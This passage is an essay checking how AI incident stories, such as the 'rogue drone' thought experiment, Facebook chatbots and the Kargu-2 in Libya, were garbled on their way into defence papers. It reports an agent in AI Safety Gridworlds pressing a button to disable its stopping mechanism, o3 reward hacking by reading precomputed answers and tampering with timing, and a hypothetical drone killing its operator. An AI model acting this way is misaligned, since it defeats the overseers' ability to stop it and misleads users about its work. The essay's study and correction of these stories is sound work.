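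All these rules deduct points, and a system trained to maximise its score will accept a deduction whenever breaking the rule earns it more. Engineers can also block an action outright. The War Zone asked why the drone would merely "lose points" for attacking its own side when its designers could have used geofencing, a software boundary around places where it may not operate. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that designers of aircraft control systems always include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" as soon as the first does something strange. This kind of safeguard doesn't depend on anyone setting the points correctly, provided that the learning system can't interfere with it.

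### What a simulator would need

The arithmetic shows only that killing the operator would pay. For a drone to learn this in training, the people who wrote the simulator would have had to put several things into it:

- The operator and the tower must exist in the simulated world, at places the drone can attack. If its only choices are to strike or spare each of ten missile sites, no amount of training will lead it to fire at anything else.
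- The veto must depend on them. Killing the operator has to end the vetoes, destroying the tower has to block them, and the drone has to be able to fire when no order arrives.
- The mission must continue, with points still counting, after the operator is dead. A programmer who ended the run at that moment would have removed the incentive, perhaps without noticing.
- The drone needs enough trials to hit on the trick by accident, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that has already occurred.

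The number of trials needed depends on the simulator. If an untrained drone fires at random at one of twelve objects (ten sites, the operator and the tower), it will hit the operator about once in every twelve shots. If it chooses among 10,000 points on a map, hitting the operator takes 10,000 shots on average. Killing the operator earns extra points only if the drone then destroys the vetoed sites in the same run. In practice, the drone's behaviour would change gradually over a great many runs, most of them clumsy, whereas Hamilton's phrase "The system started realising" suggests a sudden insight in the middle of a mission.

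One commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting* believed the test had happened and blamed its designers for not thinking to penalise attacks on the operator, calling this "beyond amateur hour". The criticism is fair to the team in the story, but that team had also modelled an operator who could die and a tower whose loss would cut the link, and people who build those details into a simulation usually have the failure in mind already.

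DeepMind researchers had built a miniature version years earlier. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues describe a small grid that a simulated agent has to cross to earn its reward. The agent may be stopped at one square along the way, but a button off to one side disables the stopping mechanism. One of the two learning algorithms they tried learned to press the button. There was no weapon or victim, and the researchers had put the button there to see whether an agent would use it. Still, a trained system disabled the means of stopping it in a real simulation, which makes this a much better citation than the drone story.

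### Specification gaming on record

After the correction, DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* collected reactions from several defence experts. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said he knew of many cases in which systems trained by reinforcement learning had done surprising things, but that these rarely involved a system "turning on its controller". More often, he said, the system took its directions literally or found a way to exploit its reward.

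Scharre's favourite example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last block fell so that it would never lose. This appears to be a program the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote in 2013. Strictly speaking, it did not use reinforcement learning. It used a recording of a person playing to work out which numbers in the game's memory should go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them. The error does not affect Scharre's argument, but it shows how easily technical details get lost when people tell a good story, even if they are experts.

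The Tetris program and the imaginary drone are both cases of specification gaming, but they differ in the means available. The pause button was already part of Tetris, so nobody had to build a special environment for the program to find it.

The drone in Hamilton's story could tell its operator from a missile site, so training it on more pictures of missile sites would not have helped. The news site TechCrunch, in a passage that Fear of Landing quotes, compared the drone to a dog that has only ever met bad guys and been given a treat for biting each one. That dog will bite everybody because it hasn't learned to tell people apart, which is a different failure that better examples might fix.

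Scharre's remark about understanding is less accurate today than the rest of what he said. In June 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On one set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs. For instance, when asked to make a program faster, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether behaviour like this matched what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times. The Tetris program had no information about what Murphy wanted, whereas a modern language model can often describe quite accurately what its user wants and still do something else.

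o3 was cheating on a test and had no controller to attack, so its behaviour was very different from killing an operator. But the METR result is also relevant to the list of things a simulator needs. The drone's designers would have had to build the opportunity for such behaviour into the simulation, whereas a model doing ordinary software work may find the scoring software within reach on the same machine. On a second set of tasks, o3 cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. METR suggested that the rate might have been higher in the first set partly because the model could see the whole scoring function.

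### What the defence experts made of it

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the most sceptical. He told DefenseScoop, "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described". When he first heard the story, he assumed Hamilton was describing a seminar exercise, which the military calls a BOGGSAT, for "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table".

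Shanahan said the incident could not have happened and Hamilton said it was plausible, but they may have been answering different questions. As Hamilton said, a drone that gets points for strikes, whether or not the operator vetoes them, does have an incentive to remove the operator. It is much less likely that an Air Force team would have built every feature the story requires, discovered the problem, fixed it with a points penalty and then seen the drone destroy the communications tower.

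Shanahan also said that the review process under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, "would have caught anything like this". That claim is harder to accept. Officials might well refuse to let such a drone into service, but people often discover a loophole in a reward only when they train a system on it. A simulator is the right place to discover one, so a simulated death would be a sign that the testing was working.

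Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said her first reaction was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". Her second was dismay that the story was getting caught up in science-fiction fears and losing its context. After the correction, she was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such cases and said any organisation working on AI should do the same. Scharre called the scenario a good thought experiment because systems sometimes do surprising things and the military should anticipate them.

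Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office and had helped to steer the latest revision of Directive 3000.09, went further. In a statement he called the thought experiment an example of the department taking safety seriously "even before a simulation, let alone a future battlefield", and said it should increase confidence in the department's ability to deploy AI safely. Thinking through hypothetical failures is sound practice, but Hamilton had said that this one came from outside the military. His talk shows that a senior officer found the idea worth repeating on a stage, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone in the department had worked through the idea or changed a design because of it. Horowitz was also hardly a neutral judge of the question.

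More information from the Air Force might have settled some of this. Shanahan wanted the service to have Hamilton explain to 20 defence reporters how it tests AI, and called the affair a lost opportunity. When DefenseScoop asked for an interview with Hamilton or more details, a spokesperson replied only that the service had quickly clarified the statement and would look for chances to share information about AI. Full Fact could not say who outside the military had come up with the thought experiment. Hamilton's correction did not explain why he had described it as something "we" had done.

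## How laboratory results reached a British concept note

Some laboratory results went almost directly from the researchers into a study for defence officials, a shorter route than the chatbot and drone stories took. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a long survey of military autonomy, opens with a list of ten AI results from the previous year. CNA, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, published the survey in January 2017.

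Two of the ten items sound a lot like the Facebook story, which did not yet exist. According to Ilachinski, one AI system "invented its own encryption scheme" without revealing to researchers how its method worked, and a translation program invented its own "interlingua" language. Ilachinski concluded from the whole list that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable". Sixteen months later, the UK Ministry of Defence quoted the study in *Human-Machine Teaming*, its concept note of May 2018. The claims can therefore be traced from the laboratory to an official document, and it is possible to check what was passed on.

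### Alice, Bob and Eve

The encryption item comes from Google's AI laboratory. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three neural networks named Alice, Bob and Eve, after the stock characters of cryptography textbooks. In the main experiment, Alice received a message of 16 random bits and a secret key of 16 random bits, and output 16 numbers. Bob was trained to reconstruct the message from those numbers and the key, and Eve was trained to reconstruct it from the numbers alone.

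Secrecy was the training objective. The researchers scored Eve on how many bits it got wrong. They scored Alice and Bob together on Bob's errors, plus a penalty for anything Eve managed to read:

(8 − e)² / 8²

where e is the number of bits Eve gets wrong. Random guessing gets 8 bits wrong, which makes the penalty zero. If Eve gets 6 wrong the penalty is about 0.06, and if Eve gets none wrong it is 1. (The researchers did not reward Alice and Bob for making Eve wrong about every bit, because Eve could then flip all its answers and be right about every bit.) Training alternated between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve, so the pair had to keep changing its code as Eve got better at breaking it.

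Six of the twenty runs failed outright. For the other fourteen, the researchers stopped training Alice and Bob and trained new Eves against them. The new Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, averaging 6.1. The researchers counted a run as a success if Bob made almost no errors and Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong, a threshold they called somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs met both conditions.

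This cipher is weak because it leaks information about the message. If Alice had used a one-time pad, flipping each message bit wherever the key had a 1 and using a fresh random key for each message, Eve would have learned nothing and got 8 bits wrong on average. Abadi and Andersen acknowledged that their approach gives "much weaker guarantees" than ordinary cryptography, which aims to resist every possible attacker and not just a few trained ones. They also tried a version with public keys, but most runs failed, and the one that seemed to work stopped working when they trained Alice and Bob further.

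Ilachinski's main claim is still close to the paper. As its abstract reports, the networks found a cipher without being taught one. The summary omits that the researchers had made secrecy the goal, whereas nobody had asked Facebook's chatbots to be hard to read.

CNA's version departs from the paper when it describes the system as "not revealing" its method, which reads as if the system kept a secret from its makers. Abadi and Andersen had access to everything inside the networks. They studied one successful run and found that flipping a single bit of the key typically made large changes to between three and six of the sixteen output numbers, so the method was not the one-time pad. They added that they "did not perform an exhaustive analysis". CNA's wording has some basis, since the paper calls neural networks "notoriously difficult to explain", but it would have been accurate, and just as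 short, to say that the researchers did not fully work out the method.

### The translator's interlingua

Google Translate supported more than 100 languages, so a separate model for every pair would in theory have meant about 10,000 models. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes training one network on many pairs instead, with a marker at the start of each sentence to name the target language. The network could also translate between some pairs for which it had seen no examples, which the researchers call zero-shot translation. For example, a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean could translate directly from Japanese to Korean.

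In this field, an interlingua is a representation of meaning that doesn't depend on the source or target language. To look for one, the researchers took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and had the model translate each version into the other two languages. At each step they recorded a list of numbers from inside the network. They compressed the resulting 9,978 lists into a three-dimensional plot, where the points clustered by meaning. For example, all the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere formed one cluster, whatever the source language.

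The results were less clear for a model trained on Portuguese, English and Spanish. Many of its zero-shot translations were in a separate region from the translations between trained pairs. The further a zero-shot translation was from its trained counterpart, the worse it tended to be (the correlation was −0.42). In their abstract, the researchers wrote only of "hints" of a universal interlingua. Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) went a little further in the company's announcement, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, where they interpreted the clusters as "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network".

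Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar numbers inside the network. These numbers are not words, and nobody could write a message in them, so neither text describes an invented language in the ordinary sense.

Ilachinski also says the interlingua's purpose was "to more effectively translate between any two languages", but the test scores suggest the opposite. The scores use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, with higher scores being better.

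| Method | Portuguese to Spanish | Spanish to Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Through English | 30.9 | 18.0 |
| Direct, with no examples of the pair | 24.8 | 9.1 |
| Direct, trained on the pair | 31.5 | not reported |

Going through English worked better both times, and for the unrelated languages the direct score was only half as high. The direct method is faster, but it works only between languages that the model has already been trained on in other pairs. The direct Portuguese-to-Spanish score was just 21.6 before the researchers added the reverse directions, from Spanish and into Portuguese. They attribute the improvement to a form of interlingua, and it is the best evidence that a shared representation helps. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) describes a network with an interlingua deliberately built in, and reports significantly better zero-shot translation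 than a fully shared model gave. This suggests that the shared model had not developed a complete interlingua on its own.

CNA's footnote doesn't help a reader discover any of this, because it cites the wrong Google post, Le and Schuster (2016), *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, published on 27 September. That post announces an earlier system, first used for Chinese to English. It never mentions an interlingua or an invented language, and it warns that "Machine translation is by no means solved." The correct source is the 22 November post by Schuster and colleagues. This looks like a simple mix-up, since Schuster co-wrote both posts and they came out eight weeks apart.

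### What "fundamentally unpredictable" rests on

These two results only weakly support Ilachinski's conclusion, because people can know what a system will do without knowing how it works. When training worked, the networks did what their designers had trained them to do, by internal means that nobody had specified.

Both projects produced some surprises. Johnson and colleagues had not expected zero-shot translation to work at all. With the encryption networks, the hardest thing to predict was whether a given run would succeed, and only half of the runs did. This would have been a good example of unpredictability, but CNA left it off its list.

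The body of the study has better evidence. Ilachinski describes image classifiers that label a panda as a gibbon after changes no person could see. He also describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s meant to discover useful rules of thumb. It named itself as the creator of one rule and kept raising that rule's rank, although the rule did nothing useful. This is an example of specification gaming, and a weapons tester would learn more from it than from the story about a secret code, but it appears on page 69, while the secret code story is on the second page of the summary.

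### What the British note took

The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the CNA study once, using its definition of autonomous systems as a display quotation on page 3 of the concept note: "autonomous systems are inherently, and irreducibly, artificially intelligent robots". The note does not mention the encryption story or the interlingua story. It also omits the Facebook chatbots, although it came out less than a year after the shutdown headlines. It mentions Facebook only as one of several companies whose AI code thieves might want.

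The concept note makes little use even of the definition it quotes from the CNA study. In the study, the quoted sentence sums up a fuller account, in which an autonomous system chooses between courses of action using its own understanding of the world and copes with situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The ministry left that account out and took the working definition in its lexicon from existing British doctrine. An annex adds that people use the word "autonomy" in too many ways to agree on a boundary, and that in the loose military sense even a landmine can qualify. It is hard to see a landmine as an artificially intelligent robot, so the CNA line is best read as decoration, like the quotations from Vladimir Putin and B. F. Skinner that open two of the chapters.

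Two other examples appear in both documents, but differences between the accounts suggest that the ministry did not take them from Ilachinski. Ilachinski, citing CNN, blames the "flash crash" of the American stock market in May 2010 on a large investor's selling program, while the ministry blames a small trader's "spoofing algorithm" and cites no source. Ilachinski took the panda example from the original research paper, and the ministry took it from a blog post by OpenAI. The researchers had calculated the pattern added to the picture from the classifier's own internals, but Ilachinski calls it "random" and the ministry attributes it to "an adversarial AI".

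The ministry also raises unpredictability in the note, warning that many advanced AI techniques are opaque and "non-deterministic", which makes them hard to certify. It doesn't cite CNA for this, and engineers had plenty of other reasons to think so, so CNA's influence here is at most suspected.

### The Top Gun claim

The note contains an overstated AI story, but it didn't come from CNA's list. In the chapter on human-machine teaming, the ministry mentions IBM's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, DeepMind's success at Go, and "AI that consistently beats Top Gun instructors in air-to-air combat". The footnote cites *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (2016), a self-described white paper by Ernest, Cohen and colleagues that introduced a program called ALPHA. ALPHA controls simulated unmanned aircraft using fuzzy logic, in which a statement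 such as "the enemy is close" can be partly true. A genetic algorithm tunes its rules by trying many versions and breeding new ones from the best.

ALPHA's best-known opponent was Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel. *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), a news item from the American defence information centre DSIAC, describes Lee as an instructor and air battle manager, the officer who directs fighters in combat. The Cincinnati radio station WVXU reported that he had trained thousands of Air Force pilots. Lee was an impressive opponent, but he served in the Air Force, and Top Gun is the US Navy's fighter school.

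Design Engineering, a trade magazine, reported that ALPHA had beaten other experts as well, so the ministry had some basis for using the plural. The magazine also lists Lee among the people who contributed "supporting technologies and research" to ALPHA. The most famous result was therefore not an independent test, though there is nothing improper about that, since developers often ask an expert on the team to try out a system.

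The contest took place in what DSIAC calls a high-fidelity air combat simulator, which WVXU places at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. AVweb's *Artificial Intelligence Outflies A Fighter Pilot* reports that the developers still planned to make the aerodynamics and sensors more realistic and to run more tests against trained pilots. Lee was surprised that ALPHA seemed instantly aware of what was happening, and that awareness depended on how much the simulated sensors let it see.

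Design Engineering reported that Lee tried repeatedly to score a kill and that ALPHA won "every time" in long engagements, but it did not give the number of fights. The word "consistently" means much more if there were three hundred fights than if there were three. Ernest, who led the work, was more modest than the coverage, and told WVXU that ALPHA was "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem".

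The ministry refers to ALPHA twice, and the wording varies a good deal between its two references and the earlier coverage.

| Where | Who lost | What ALPHA did |
|---|---|---|
| DSIAC | Expert tacticians | "won out" |
| Design Engineering's headline | "Top Gun" tactical experts | "consistently beats" |
| The ministry's first reference, in a footnote | US fighter pilots | "already capable of dominating" |
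| The ministry's second reference, in the main text | Top Gun instructors | "consistently beats" |

The ministry's first reference keeps the word "simulated" and cites the University of Cincinnati's magazine. Its sentence about ALPHA needing no more power than a $35 computer matches DSIAC's almost word for word, presumably because both draw on the university's publicity. The second reference resembles the Design Engineering headline, but the ministry doesn't cite it, so we can only suspect that the ministry borrowed from it. The sentence in the second reference omits "simulated", though the word appears in the title of the paper cited in the footnote.

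In fairness to the ministry, it used the Top Gun example to argue for caution. The passage is "a cautionary tale about over-extrapolating when computers outperform humans". Many observers, the ministry writes, took such victories as the beginning of the end for human cognitive dominance, and it disagrees with them. Its counterexample is a chess tournament in 2005 that allowed any combination of people and computers, where two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters with strong machines. The exaggeration therefore helps the side that the ministry is arguing against, and an accurate account of ALPHA would have served it better. (The chess example was itself thirteen years old by then. In another footnote, the ministry reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess "at the very highest level" in four hours.)

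The earlier reference matters more because it supports a forecast that unmanned aircraft could make some existing forces obsolete by reacting faster and anticipating tactics better than people do. ALPHA is the only evidence in that footnote. The forecast may well be right, but wins over a few experts in a simulator are weak evidence for a judgement about which aircraft a country will need.

### Why staff papers collect such examples

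Part of the reason is that Ilachinski's study covers AI, robots, swarms, complexity theory, weapons testing and Pentagon procurement, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of these. It places the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, in Britain rather than New Hampshire. It also states that the Go program AlphaGo "does not use look-ahead search", although the same paragraph cites a paper with "tree search" in its title. A specialist would have caught either error quickly, but checking a survey this wide takes many specialists.

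Other researchers also had very little time to test or criticise the results. The encryption paper appeared in October 2016 and the interlingua post in late November, and CNA published Ilachinski's survey in January. Ilachinski had a good reason to hurry, though. If he had waited for every result to be confirmed, his survey would have been out of date by the time it appeared. The Pentagon was taking 91 months on average to get from the first study of the options for a new system to its initial use. In roughly the same time, AI researchers had gone from early experiments with deep learning to beating one of the world's best Go players.

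Another problem is the reliance on summaries. Seven of the ten items on CNA's list cite research papers, two cite journalism and one cites a company blog. But each item gets only about a sentence, which is enough to give the result but says very little about how the researchers got it. The last item credits an AI with 99 per cent accuracy in "reviewing millions of mammograms". The title of the paper in the footnote refers to natural-language processing, a technique for text, so the software was apparently reading doctors' written findings and not the X-ray images. A reader of the list could easily think that a machine had replaced the radiologist.

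The ministry relied more heavily on the press. Its footnotes include Wired, Vanity Fair, TechCrunch, the Washington Post and a YouTube video. A busy officer can easily open and read these, and they are probably good enough for many of the note's points. Even when a note cites research, the writer may have taken the claim from a headline and added the paper afterwards. The footnote to the Top Gun sentence cites a journal article, but the sentence's wording is closer to the trade press.

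## Where the chatbot and drone stories appear in defence papers

The stories about Facebook's chatbots and Colonel Hamilton's drone do not appear in the discussions of AI risk in five documents written by or for governments between 2018 and 2026. The five include the American threat assessment of 2026 and the latest edition of Britain's main foresight report. The idea that either story shaped official threat assessments is still only a suspicion.

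The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) is a briefing for members of the US Congress. *AI and International Security* (2023) comes from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), whose main readers are diplomats. *GST 7* is the UK Ministry of Defence's abbreviation for the seventh edition of *Global Strategic Trends*. The other two documents are the ministry's 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming and the American agencies' Annual Threat Assessment.

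All five papers came out after corrections were available. The Register had debunked the chatbot story by 1 August 2017, and Full Fact dates the Royal Aeronautical Society's notice about the drone to 2 June 2023.

| Document | Kind | Published | Stories already in circulation | AI episodes it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Briefing for legislators | April 2018 | Chatbots | A panda mistaken for a gibbon, a Tesla crash |
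| UK note on human-machine teaming | Concept note | May 2018 | Chatbots | The panda, the 2010 "flash crash" |
| UNIDIR | Institute study | October 2023 | Both | Invented scenarios, labelled as such |
| *GST 7* | Foresight report | 2024 | Both | Covid X-ray software, Amazon's recruiting tool |
| US Annual Threat Assessment | Threat assessment | March 2026 | Both | None |

Repeating either story would matter most in the American threat assessment, but the agencies cite no incident in their warning about keeping humans in control.

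The list is short and weighted towards documents that many people review before publication. It includes no committee transcript, NATO study or military journal. Either story is more likely to appear in those sources, because witnesses can speak freely to a committee and far fewer people review an officer's article than review a threat assessment.

The sixth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* is also more likely than the seventh to contain the chatbot story. The UK Ministry of Defence began work on it in early 2016 and published it in 2018, so the shutdown headlines appeared during the research. The team looked for topics partly by counting publications, which favours whatever people are already writing about, and described its approach as "journalistic". The introduction and the account of methods don't mention the chatbots, but this is weak evidence because such an example would belong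 in the thematic chapters. If one of those chapters does contain the story, DCDC, the ministry's think tank, could not easily disown it, because the sixth edition's disclaimer, unlike the seventh's, includes a statement that the findings represent the centre's view.

### Smaller errors that did get through

The documents do contain some garbled AI stories, but duller ones.

The Congressional Research Service took its panda picture from Ilachinski's survey for CNA, which it cites by page number. Ilachinski mistakenly called the faint pattern that makes the classifier label the panda a gibbon "random", though researchers had calculated it. The briefing for Congress calls the pattern "some random distortion", a mistake that very probably also came from the survey.

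One wrong adjective changes what the example proves. A simple classifier might multiply each number in a picture by a weight and add up the results, with all the weights the same size, w, but some positive and some negative. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers.

- An attacker who knows the weights can nudge every number by a tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the total. The nudges all add up, and the total moves by 150,000 × ε × w.
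- If the nudges go in random directions, most of them cancel out. The total typically moves by only √150,000 × ε × w, which is about 387 × ε × w.

The calculated pattern has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one that looks equally faint. Real image classifiers are more complicated than this, but they are vulnerable for much the same reason.

A member of Congress who reads "random" may imagine a drone that mistakes one thing for another because of dust on the lens. But the panda picture is evidence that someone who knows a classifier well can fool it on purpose. The Service first uses the picture to illustrate unpredictability, where it fits badly, and later refers back to it more aptly as something an adversary might do deliberately. The Service doesn't need the panda to support its claim that AI fails in unexpected ways, because it has better examples, such as a program that learned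 to read from Wikipedia and other formal texts and then could not make sense of Twitter posts.

The briefing also describes an incident that did happen. The Service says that in January 2018 a Tesla Model 3 on autopilot hit a parked fire engine at 65 miles an hour, largely because the driver trusted the system too much. The car was a Model S, and federal investigators later put its speed at about 31 miles an hour. Their findings came out in 2019, so the Service can't be faulted for missing them. The investigators also blamed the driver's overreliance on the system, so the Service drew the right lesson from the crash.

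The Service also makes a more serious error that doesn't involve an incident story. It writes that most AI systems show "emergent behavior", meaning that they keep changing their own workings in response to whatever they encounter. Most systems then in use did not do this, because they had stopped learning before they were deployed. The chatbot headlines also described a machine that rewrites itself, but there is no sign that they led to the Service's error.

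The Service uses the claim to argue that tests before deployment may not predict how a system behaves afterwards. The worry is sound, but for most systems the risk is that they will meet conditions nobody tested, not that they will change. Those systems need a wider range of tests before they are fielded, whereas a weapon that keeps learning has to be retested for as long as it is in use.

### Invented cases with labels on them

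Four months after Hamilton's correction, UNIDIR invented a much less dramatic example of specification gaming than the rogue drone. In it, a target-recognition system earns a reward for detecting military trucks in an area, and learns to circle a single truck and detect it repeatedly. If each detection is worth one point, a system that searches the whole area and finds six trucks scores 6, while one that detects the same truck twenty times scores 20. The designers could reward the system only once for each truck, but it would then have to tell whether two sightings were of the same truck, which is difficult when an army buys hundreds of identical ones.

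A footnote calls this a "hypothetical situation" and names and cites the example behind it. Hamilton's audience did not get this information.

The older example is about a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. According to UNIDIR's footnote, "the system learned it did not need to clean the entire room". It could throw dust into a corner, collect it, and start again. The past tense makes this sound like a real event, but the robot closely resembles a thought experiment in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner could score well by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. If the example comes from there, the footnote labels one hypothetical as hypothetical but presents another as an event. This does no harm here, because the vacuum cleaner story won't change defence policy. But the story of Hamilton's drone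 changed in the same way, and here the change appears in an otherwise carefully sourced footnote.

UNIDIR also presents its own drone story, under the heading "Incident Scenario". A surveillance drone is following movements along a disputed border when its vision system fails over cluttered terrain, and it strays into the neighbouring country at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for an attack and shoot back. A footnote refers readers to technical reviews of the equipment involved. Without the heading, the passage could pass for a news item. The story is more useful to diplomats than Hamilton's because it requires only a navigation error and a nervous neighbour.

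UNIDIR is less careful with numbers. It quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that "98% of researchers work on making AI more capable, not safer", but offers no data for the figure. It gives his name and the date of the interview, so readers can at least see that this is one person's estimate.

### Real cases in the British foresight report

The ministry's *GST 7* includes neither story, though either would have fit in several places, including its passages on human-machine teaming, autonomous weapons and programs that process language. A box on bias describes two real AI failures.

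The first is about "triage algorithms" during the Covid pandemic that rated chest X-rays as more serious if the patient had been lying down, because the worst cases in their training data came from patients too ill to stand. The footnote cites a 2021 article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review. In Heaven's account, a research group made this mistake with a model it had trained itself. The ministry's version turns that single research model into a class of software that was apparently used to sort patients.

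The ministry concludes that bias often comes from training data, and an accurate version of the story would support that equally well. Readers would only get the number of affected hospitals wrong.

The second case is Amazon's abandoned recruiting program, which had learned a bias against women from ten years of data. The ministry gets the essentials right, but its footnote cites a 2021 column from the Forbes Human Resources Council instead of the 2018 Reuters investigation the story came from. Anyone checking the story would have to go through the column first.

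In the same chapter, the ministry considers it likely that AI will surpass humans "on image-based tasks by 2030". The footnote cites a news item whose title is about GPT-3, a language model, matching college undergraduates at reasoning, which seems an odd basis for a forecast about images. Six years earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that image-recognition programs overtook people in 2010, which is about five years too early for the benchmark that people usually mean. The two documents therefore place the same milestone twenty years apart, each with a footnote. Some of the gap may come from the two writers having different tasks in mind, but neither makes that clear.

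The ministry was not necessarily careless. It reports that more than 10,000 people contributed in some way, and that its staff frequently tested findings with experts for logic and quality of evidence. It also tried large language models during the work, and its staff always cross-checked the results. This process may well have kept out the killer drone story, because somebody would have objected to it. It is less good at catching the X-ray mistake, because an expert on bias would agree with everything in that box and have no reason to check the source in the footnote.

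### A campaign keeps the conclusion

Campaigners brought the drone story into the policy debate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, responded to the headlines in *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone*. It called the reports "deeply concerning", acknowledged that the Air Force had confirmed there was no AI simulation, and added that "it nevertheless shows the urgent need for international law".

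The argument here depends heavily on the word "nevertheless". A simulated killing would have been some evidence of how such systems behave, but a thought experiment is not. The campaign's case for a treaty rests on arguments about human control over the use of force that the coalition was making long before Hamilton's talk, so leaving out the drone story would not have weakened the statement.

The Stop Killer Robots statement repeats the story and includes the correction. Stop Killer Robots is a pressure group with no official role, so its statement is not a defence document and does not belong in the table.

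### Two paragraphs about Libya

Garbled stories also pass from official reports to the press. In 2021 journalists reported an AI milestone based on a passage in an official report, though its authors had never announced one.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, wrote the report. Libya had been in a civil war between the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, which Turkey was arming, and the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. The report is 548 pages long, and the passage that made the news comes from two paragraphs on how Turkish equipment changed the course of the war in 2020.

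After describing frigates, howitzers, rocket launchers, jammers and remotely piloted drones, the panel writes that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" either by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a group in which it counts the Kargu-2, from the manufacturer STM, along with other loitering munitions. A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish one with four rotors. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" with no data link to an operator.

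To conclude from this that the first autonomous killing had taken place, a reader would have to establish that a Kargu-2 struck Haftar's troops, that it chose its target without an operator, that somebody died, and that no such weapon had killed anyone before.

The evidence for the strike is fairly good. The "or" in the panel's sentence leaves open which kind of weapon hit the convoys, but the panel evidently believed that both kinds had taken part, because its next paragraph describes the retreating troops as facing "continual harassment" from the drones and the autonomous weapons.

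It is harder to tell whether the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. The panel's phrase "were programmed" is stronger evidence than a sales brochure because it describes the weapons in Libya. But the panel then calls this a "capability", and the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode. The panel does not describe any attack in which the autonomous mode was on.

The panel does not say whether the Kargu-2 killed anyone. The sometimes quoted phrase "suffered significant casualties" is from a sentence that directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. That sentence begins with "These" and says the losses came even when "these" were in a passive electro-optical role to avoid jamming, which can describe a missile system but hardly a soldier. Crews may have died in the Pantsirs, but the panel neither gives a number nor attributes a death to any one weapon.

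The panel also does not call anything a first. Its list of embargo violations includes the Harpy, an Israeli-made loitering munition, in an entry dated seven weeks before the one for the Kargu-2. The Harpy has been on the market since the 1990s. It homes in on radar signals and dives on their source without an operator picking the target. If a Harpy had ever killed a radar crew, it would have a better claim than the Kargu-2 to being the first autonomous weapon to kill people.

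The panel gave precise details of some strikes it had investigated. It reports that at about 10 p.m. on 3 June 2020, explosions in or near homes in Qasr Bin Ghashir killed 17 civilians, nine of them from one family, and injured 16 others. It does not name the weapon because its images were not sharp enough. The Kargu-2 passage gives no date, place or number of dead. The date in the list of violations, 27 May 2020, is when the panel identified the weapon's transfer to Libya, and the entry does not mention an attack.

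The sourcing is also vague. A single footnote covers the whole section on how the war changed. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two policy papers by outside researchers, the panel's own analysis and "social media commentary". A reader can't tell which of these the sentence about the Kargu-2 is based on.

The panel's task was to establish that Turkey had sent weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo, and sending a Kargu-2 was a breach whether the drone was autonomous or under manual control. The panel's broader judgement, that Turkish technology decided the campaign in western Libya, also rests on the frigates, the air defences and the larger drones. Both conclusions would stand without the words "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the report.

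### The headlines

The report came out in March 2021, but few people outside the specialist world noticed the passage for two months. According to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report it. Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by the American public radio station WRVO (2021), that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case. His wording was fair, although the Harpy makes even "first known" debatable.

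The general press followed at the end of May, with Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) among the earlier articles. *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* gave much the same account. In all of them, the headline makes a stronger claim than the text.

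| Article | In the headline | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "The age of killer robots" | "If confirmed"; unclear whether any soldiers died |
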